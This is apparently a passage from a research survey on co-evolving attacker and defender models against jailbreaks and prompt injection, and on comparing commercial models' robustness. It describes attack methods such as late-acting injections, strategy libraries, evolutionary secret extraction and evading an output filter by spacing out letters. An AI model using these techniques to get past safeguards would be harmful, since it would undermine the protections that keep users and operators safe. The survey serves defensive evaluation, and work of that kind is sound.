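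Overall performance on ordinary tasks did not fall. In one test, the original model and the final defender each completed 127 of 157 tasks. The final defender completed seven fewer of the 97 tasks from AgentDojo and seven more of the 60 from a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Performance may have shifted between kinds of task, but either change could be due to chance.

### AgentSafeEvo and the cost of robustness

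*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more freedom by letting it write the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return. The attacks cover six categories, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and misinformation. The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3-8B, and half of the starting points for tasks are benign.

A larger model scores each of the defender's attempts, giving +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for meeting the legitimate part of the request. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal gets +1 on the second score too. The attacker's score for a task is the negative of the defender's average score.

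This creates a problem for training. The attacker scores highest on tasks that the defender fails every time, but the defender learns nothing from them, because the method works by comparing attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues therefore give each task a weight,

weight = 1 + λ × (spread − average spread) / (largest deviation from the average spread),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on that task and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the defender scores −2 on every attempt at one task, and −2 on half of its attempts and +2 on the other half at another. The spreads are 0 and 2, so with λ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. Both models then learn more from the task whose outcome is still in doubt.

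Both models improved over training, as measured by cross-play on 100 task starting points held out from training. Against the original defender, the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.81% for the initial attacker and 92.59% for the final one. The final defender reduced the final attacker's ASR to 49.82%, so about half the attacks still succeeded against a defender trained with that attacker.

The gain in robustness came with little or no measurable loss in accuracy on BFCL-V3, a test of choosing and calling tools correctly. The final defender scored 65.98% and the original model 66.13%, a difference within the variation between runs. Accuracy rose from 30.28% to 43.72% on ALFWorld, which tests planning in a simulated environment, and from 21.84% to 48.04% on ToolHop, which requires combining the results of several tools.

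Comparisons between different versions of the training show more complicated results. The table's figures are percentages, and the attack success rate (ASR) comes from Agent-SafetyBench, a separate benchmark of agent safety.

| Defender | ASR | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.1 | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Trained against a fixed attacker | 31.0 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
| Co-trained, no task weights | 22.9 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
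| Co-trained, weights for both sides | 17.8 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| Co-trained, weights for defender only | 15.5 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Co-trained, weights for attacker only | 14.1 | 29.1 | 40.8 |

From the first row to the fourth, the defenders become both safer and more capable. The last two are safer still but worse at planning. The last three rows form the Pareto front for ASR and ALFWorld accuracy. This front is only a rough estimate because it is based on six defenders from one project, and better training might move it.

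The large gains on ALFWorld and ToolHop also do not prove that the defender became robust without losing capability. It practised on many tasks that required several tool calls, which could have improved its planning with or without attacks. Training against a fixed attacker already raised the ToolHop score to 39.4%. If practice on the same tasks without attacks would have raised it to 55%, for example, then making the defender robust lowered its score by seven points, even though the final score was far above the original.

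### CoDeL and unfamiliar attacks

In *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), only the defender's weights change. The attacker is a search program that uses GLM-5.2 to write prompt injections. It tries different places in a task, methods and wordings for the injection, and returns to the branches of the search that have worked best against the current defender.

The search also favours attacks that take effect late. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo so that the harmful step looked like a normal part of the user's task and came several actions after the injection. The attackers' goals stayed the same, but the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against one existing defence, Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against another, TSGuard. A defence can therefore do well on a standard benchmark partly because the benchmark's attacks are easy to spot.

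After CoDeL's training, the ASR on AgentDojo fell from 36.4% to 4.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, while benign utility rose from 63.2% to 77.9%. Yang and colleagues also tested the defender on two collections of attacks that adapt to the defence and were not used in its training. The ASR was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI. Meta-SecAlign, the best of the three other defences tested, had ASRs of 18.9% and 17.5%.

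This is better evidence of general robustness than a low score against the training attacker. However, both collections are built on AgentDojo, so the defender faced new attacks in a familiar setting. A third test used 132 late-acting attacks from CoDeL's own search program. The defender had not encountered these attacks before, but it had trained against others produced by the same method.

Yang and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. The attack success rate on that set fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually reached zero. But in the final AgentDojo test the rate was 9.7%, compared with 4.2% for the co-evolved defender. Most of the published rates correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 118, which suggests the test had about that many. If so, the two defenders differed by only six or seven attacks, which could be due to chance.

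### DARWIN's objection

A defender can become very good at resisting the attacker it trained against without becoming robust in general. The most direct evidence comes from DARWIN, in which Qi and colleagues attacked the defender models released by two earlier co-evolution projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA). They report an attack success rate of over 92% against every model.

MAGIC and LSA both concern jailbreaks. In MAGIC, reinforcement learning alternately trains a small model to rewrite harmful requests and another to respond safely. In LSA, the attacker learns from records of successful jailbreaks, and the defender then trains on the attacker's prompts. DARWIN's attacker instead builds up a library of strategies. It collects some from public sources, makes others by combining and altering existing ones, and keeps those that work on a test model. When an attempt fails,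 it uses the response to choose another strategy to add to the prompt.

A defender learns only from the attacks that its training partner produces. A low attack success rate at the end of training could therefore mean that the defender has become robust, that it has learned to resist only that partner's usual attacks, or that the partner has become a weak attacker.

The 92% figure does not show that co-evolution was useless. In its main tests, DARWIN's attack could make up to 60 attempts at each request, twice as many as the attacker in RvB, so even a defence that stopped nearly every attempt could fail on most requests. The same attack succeeded on 93.7% of a standard set of harmful requests against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so few current models would pass this test. Measuring what co-evolution achieved requires comparing the 92% with the result for the same models before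 co-evolution, including how many attempts each success took. Two of DARWIN's authors also worked on MAGIC, so the criticism is unlikely to reflect only rivalry between groups.

CoER's results give a similar reason for caution. Its final round of training cut the ASR from 25.8% to 0.2% against an attacker from its own run. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defender from before and after that round on the AgentLAB benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the attacker. There the round reduced the ASR only from 15.8% to 14.1%, a difference of 16 cases out of 949 that could be due to chance. The original model's rate was 37.4%, so the earlier co-training had helped against an unfamiliar attacker, but the final round's near-perfect result apparently did not carry over. The two tests use different tasks and rules, so it is unclear exactly how much of the gap comes from the change of attacker.

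Zhang and colleagues also kept training a CoER attacker against the frozen final defender, and its success rate never exceeded 0.6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker started at about 0.4% and so had very few successes to learn from. It also came from the population that had helped produce the defender's training data.

### DACE and more varied attackers

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by making the training attacker more varied. It reports that the average success rate of MAGIC's attacker against four models it had not trained with fell from 43.9% after 150 training steps to 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. Its success rate against MAGIC's own defender also fell, to 3.8%, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. MAGIC's defender may therefore appear robust late in training partly because the attacker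 has become weaker.

DACE divides attacks into 120 types by combining 12 categories of harm with 10 styles of attack. The attacker earns a bonus for types that are rare among its stored successes. The bonus uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacks are spread over the types:

bonus = (entropy gained by adding this attack) / (largest gain possible from any type),

or zero if the new attack makes the collection less even. Suppose there were only three types and the collection held 6, 3 and 1 attacks of each. A new attack of the rarest type would earn the full bonus of 1, one of the middle type about 0.19, and one of the commonest type nothing. The bonus is halved if the attack fails.

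The defender practises on stored attacks as well as new ones. For each stored attack, the program estimates the probability that it still works as

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures).

At the start of each round, it multiplies both counts by 0.9 so older results matter less as the defender changes. It then favours attacks that probably still work, but occasionally chooses one whose estimate is uncertain.

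The table gives the ASR in percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. None of these attack methods was used in training.

| Attack | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 43.9 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 44.4 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| Tree of attacks (TAP) | 63.8 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| Strategy library (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 75.0 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| Multi-turn attacks (X-Teaming) | 94.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

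Co-evolution improved robustness to attackers outside the training run, and greater variety improved it further. But the defender did best against its own attacker. In cross-play between attackers and defenders from the same round, the ASR stayed between 1.6% and 3.4%. The outside attacks allowed repeated attempts and were judged by a different model, which accounts for some of the difference between 3.4% and 79.1%, but probably not all of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly closes the gap in multi-turn attacks. They also took the MAGIC results from the earlier publication instead of rerunning its defender, and their main tests do not include DARWIN's attack.

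DACE preserved most general capability. MMLU accuracy was 73.3% before training and 73.5% afterwards. GPQA accuracy fell from 34.2% to 32.4% for this model but rose from 23.4% to 25.9% for a Llama model, so there is no consistent sign of a loss.

Qi and colleagues respond by leaving the protected model unchanged and continually updating a separate guard. They tested the guard on whole families of attacks excluded from its training. Continued updates reduced the attack success rate from 54% for an early version to 26% for the latest, compared with 49% for a guard trained against a fixed set of strategies.

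### The missing capability-only defender

None of these five studies includes in its main experiments a defender trained only for capability, with the same starting weights and the same amount of training on the same ordinary tasks, but no attacks and no reward for safety. The control groups in CoER and AgentSafeEvo trained against fixed attacks or a fixed attacker, so they show what co-evolution adds to adversarial training but not how training for capability alone affects robustness.

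One of CoDeL's experiments comes closer. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples that included resisting attacks. After this training, its attack success rate was 14.4% and its benign utility was 45.6%. They then ran one version of reinforcement learning without the safety reward, scoring the model only for progress on the user's task and correct formatting. Benign utility rose to 64.7%, and the attack success rate rose to 23.7%.

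One would expect this if training for capability weakened earlier safety training. The full version, which also rewarded safety, did better on both measures, with a benign utility of 77.9% and an attack success rate of 4.2%. The loss of robustness therefore looks avoidable, as it did for the reasoning model s1.1-7B.

However, the experiment is not a clean test. Three quarters of the training prompts were meant to contain attacks, even in the version without a safety reward. The reward for progress may also have partly protected the model, because an agent that follows an attacker's instruction often wastes a step of the user's task. And if the test had about 118 cases, the rise in ASR amounts to 11 more successful attacks, which chance could just about explain.

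CoER's setup would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could remove the attacks from all 12,705 training tasks and train the same Qwen model with a score of 1 for each completed task and −0.2 for each failure. They could then attack this model, the original model and the co-trained defender with both GPT-5.4 and CoER's attackers. If CoER's attacker succeeded against the new model more often than the 41.3% it achieved against the original, that would suggest that training for capability had weakened the model. Scores on ordinary tasks would also show whether co-training had reduced the defender's capability gains.

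## From laboratory results to deployed systems

Most of the co-evolution studies defended a single model, with at most a guard or a set of instructions around it. Commercial products usually add filters on the model's inputs and outputs, permissions that limit what it can do, and monitoring that can get an attacker's account suspended. Developers can also update any of these parts at short notice. Some commercial systems now withstand attacks that easily defeat others, but the results depend heavily on how each test counts attempts and successes.

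### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared the Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, listed here in order of release. Franco ran two automated jailbreak methods on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud and malware. One method, the tree of attacks, is adaptive. The other rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. The table's figures are percentages.

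| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both methods | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| ASR, tree of attacks | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| ASR among replies, tree of attacks | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| ASR among replies, persuasion | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest model, was the least robust of the three. Most of the difference between the two Fable models comes from persuasion, which succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

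Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts. Among the attempts that got a reply, the tree of attacks worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so Franco attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under that method to the empty replies. An empty reply still stops the attacker, so the first three rows are the better guide to risk. But the study included no harmless requests, so we can't tell from it how often Fable 5 would also fail to answer ordinary users. If Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 less prone to needless refusals, that change might also have made the model somewhat less robust.

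The attacks on Fable 5.1 came some months later and used a newer model to write the prompts, so a stronger attacker could explain part of the increase. Franco points out that a stronger attacker should not have made any category safer, yet the tree of attacks' success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco also argues that the two models were equally vulnerable to the tree of attacks when they replied, but the published rates are 9.7% and 12.1%. Repeating the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show whether it contributed to the increase. Until then, Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

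Fable 5 ranks first regardless of how many judges must confirm a success. Opus 4.8 ranks last if one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 ranks last if more are required.

The models also had different weaknesses. Across both methods, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1% or less against the Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. A developer can strengthen one kind of refusal and weaken another in the same update, so a model's release date does not indicate how well it resists attacks on each kind of request. Franco did not measure capability, so the results do not show whether a gain in capability caused the decline.

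### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for reusable attacks. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and tested the models in late June and July 2026. Their requests covered five areas, which were cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive). They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

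The team built its attacks by combining 67 known techniques. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. The table shows the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. The figure for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost |
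|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These are the costs for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. The zeros also don't show that no attack works. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could still be about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 or more could work.

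Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, which helps explain how Fable 5 could have no universal jailbreaks and still give hundreds of harmful answers in Franco's study. The two studies also defined success differently. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, although nearly a tenth of Franco's cybersecurity attempts against it succeeded. An attack that works on one request in ten is far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

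Updates had mixed effects here too. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. Timm and colleagues think the two strongest models benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences. They say the weaker models could close the gap with methods that other developers already use.

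### Prompt-injection results from system cards

Developers publish some of their own security tests in system cards. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security researcher Schneier (2026), quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

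| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The card also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. With that many scenarios, attacks of the same kind could still succeed about 2% of the time.

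Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known prompt injections through connected services. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models included no prompt-injection results. Customers therefore have less to compare, but the omission is not evidence that Gemini is more or less robust.

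### Are the most capable systems the weakest?

Developers' leading models are not consistently more or less robust to adversarial inputs than other models. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan comparison, and Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, was more robust than Terra and Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were also their developers' leading models when FAR.AI tested them, but both were easy to break.

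*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reports little relationship between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute's testers eventually broke every system, but for some models the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes this increase to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence.

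F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, also found large differences in security between models of similar capability. In July 2026, the latest leading models scored roughly 38% to 53% on its capability measure, but their scores on its security index, where higher is better, ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In a later edition, on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High ranks third with 93.31. A developer can apparently move from the bottom of such a table to near the top within a few releases.

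These comparisons make it unlikely that a highly capable system must be weak against adversarial inputs. But as in the earlier comparisons of released models, differences in safety work could hide a loss of robustness caused by training for capability.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. In one of its 21 scenarios, an author tries to influence a reviewer with a forged score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

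| Defender | ASR after round 1 | ASR after round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

More attempts would raise the attack success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues also ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, it won none of 36, although it still had 15 attempts. In those three scenarios, the attacker's wins came mostly from learning from its failures rather than from having more attempts.

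Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment, the ASR was 57.4% when the defender started afresh in each round and 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. A product that can recognise repeated attempts from the same person may therefore be safer than these tests suggest, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

The Gray Swan results also depend on the number of attempts. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 38%. The measured rate is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The success rate for a persistent attacker therefore cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

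VentureBeat reports a more extreme example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the ASR was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% within 200. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A single ASR for Opus 4.6 would therefore mean little without the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

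An attacker may be able to target many agents at once instead of trying repeatedly against one person. Suppose someone plants an instruction on a popular web page and 10,000 agents read it. If it works on 0.1% of them, the attacker succeeds about ten times.

### Which layer stopped the attack

A product can also pass a test because of a part that nobody meant to evaluate. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built a test platform in which an attacker and a separate defence compete over a shared target model. One defence was a deliberately minimal filter. In a run of 30 rounds, the model itself refused every attack, so the filter received a perfect defence rate of 1.000 without blocking anything.

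Shen and colleagues therefore also report an "attributed" defence rate, which counts only rounds in which the defence blocked an attack or altered the reply. The attributed rate was 0.000 for the minimal filter. Both rates were 1.000 for another defence, which blocked all six attacks it faced.

The attributed rate can still overstate a defence's effect, because it includes blocked attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 attacks unaided, and a filter blocks 50 of the 100, including five of the ten that would have worked. The defence rate is then 95% and the attributed rate is 50%, but the filter has prevented only five successful attacks. ACEA records the information needed for this last figure, because it also sends blocked attacks to the model, without delivering the answer.

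The target model mattered more than the defence in these tests. With the same weak filter and the same attacker, the attack success rate was 0% on one model, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70% on a small Mistral model. Results also varied between repeated runs, with three runs of one pairing giving 20%, 0% and 20%.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of the layers by switching them on and off. They hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions and used an evolutionary search to improve the attacks. Five defences that relied on a model had no near-total leak in the first 25 rounds, but all five had one by round 277. A simple filter outside the model, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, allowed no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, though other defences were also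 switched on for some of them.

This perfect record is partly due to the scoring. The output filter and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact pieces of the hidden text, so a secret written with a space between each letter could have passed the filter without being counted. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. However, when they combined every defence except the output filter, the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10, too low to include even one complete secret. Combining imperfect defences therefore worked much better than their conclusion suggests.

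Customers may not all get the same layers of safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results for each major way a developer offers a model, instead of once per model. Cisco got very different results when it tested Grok with reasoning on and off, which illustrates why separate reporting is useful.

### Judges, stand-in models and simulated harm

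Errors by automated judges distort low and high success rates in different ways. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those error rates applied everywhere, then

measured ASR = 0.764 × true ASR + 0.023 × (1 − true ASR).

A true ASR of 1% would be measured as about 3%, and most of the recorded successes would be mistakes. A true ASR of 95% would be measured as about 73%, just below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard may therefore have missed some very effective attacks. The underestimate is probably smaller for the strongest attacks, since a judge is less likely to miss a complete and detailed answer.

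Many co-evolution studies use small open models because researchers can train them and run thousands of attacks with little compute. Attacks developed on such models may not work on products. NIST, the US standards agency, held a competition with Gray Swan and reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they replayed successful attacks. Those developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If an attack evolved on a small model fails against a product, a stronger attacker might still succeed.

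Most tests also don't show whether an attack would cause real harm. The agents in Jain and colleagues' main experiment had no working tools, and the secrets were invented. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers about weapons were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Such tests can make the danger look greater than it is if the answer is wrong or if the product asks the user to confirm an action. They can also make it look smaller, because an agent with access to real accounts may do much more damage than the test allowed.

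### What a co-evolution result can support

The table applies these limits to the kinds of result that co-evolution studies report.

| Laboratory result | Reasonable inference about a product | Inference that needs further tests |
|---|---|---|
| A co-trained defender has a low ASR against its training partner. | The same training may help against similar attacks. | The product will resist outside attackers. DARWIN's attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against earlier co-trained defenders. |
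| A co-evolved defender beats one trained on fixed attacks when both face held-out attackers. | Co-evolution is worth trying on the product's own model. | The gain will be as large in a product that already has several safeguards. |
| An evolved attack breaks a small open model. | The developer should try the same method on the product. | The product has the same weakness. |
| An evolved attacker fails to break a defence. | The defence withstands that attacker with that number of attempts. | A stronger or more persistent attacker would also fail. |
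| No attack succeeds while a new filter is on. | The system as a whole withstood those attacks. | The filter was responsible. This requires running the same attacks without it. |
| Scores on ordinary benchmark tasks do not fall. | The defence probably causes no large loss on similar tasks. | Real users will see no more needless refusals. |
| Evolved instructions protect one model. | They are a good starting point for that version of the model. | They will still work after the developer updates or replaces the model. |
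| A defender becomes both more robust and more capable. | A product that starts in a similar position may be able to improve on both. | Training for capability alone would leave robustness unchanged. |
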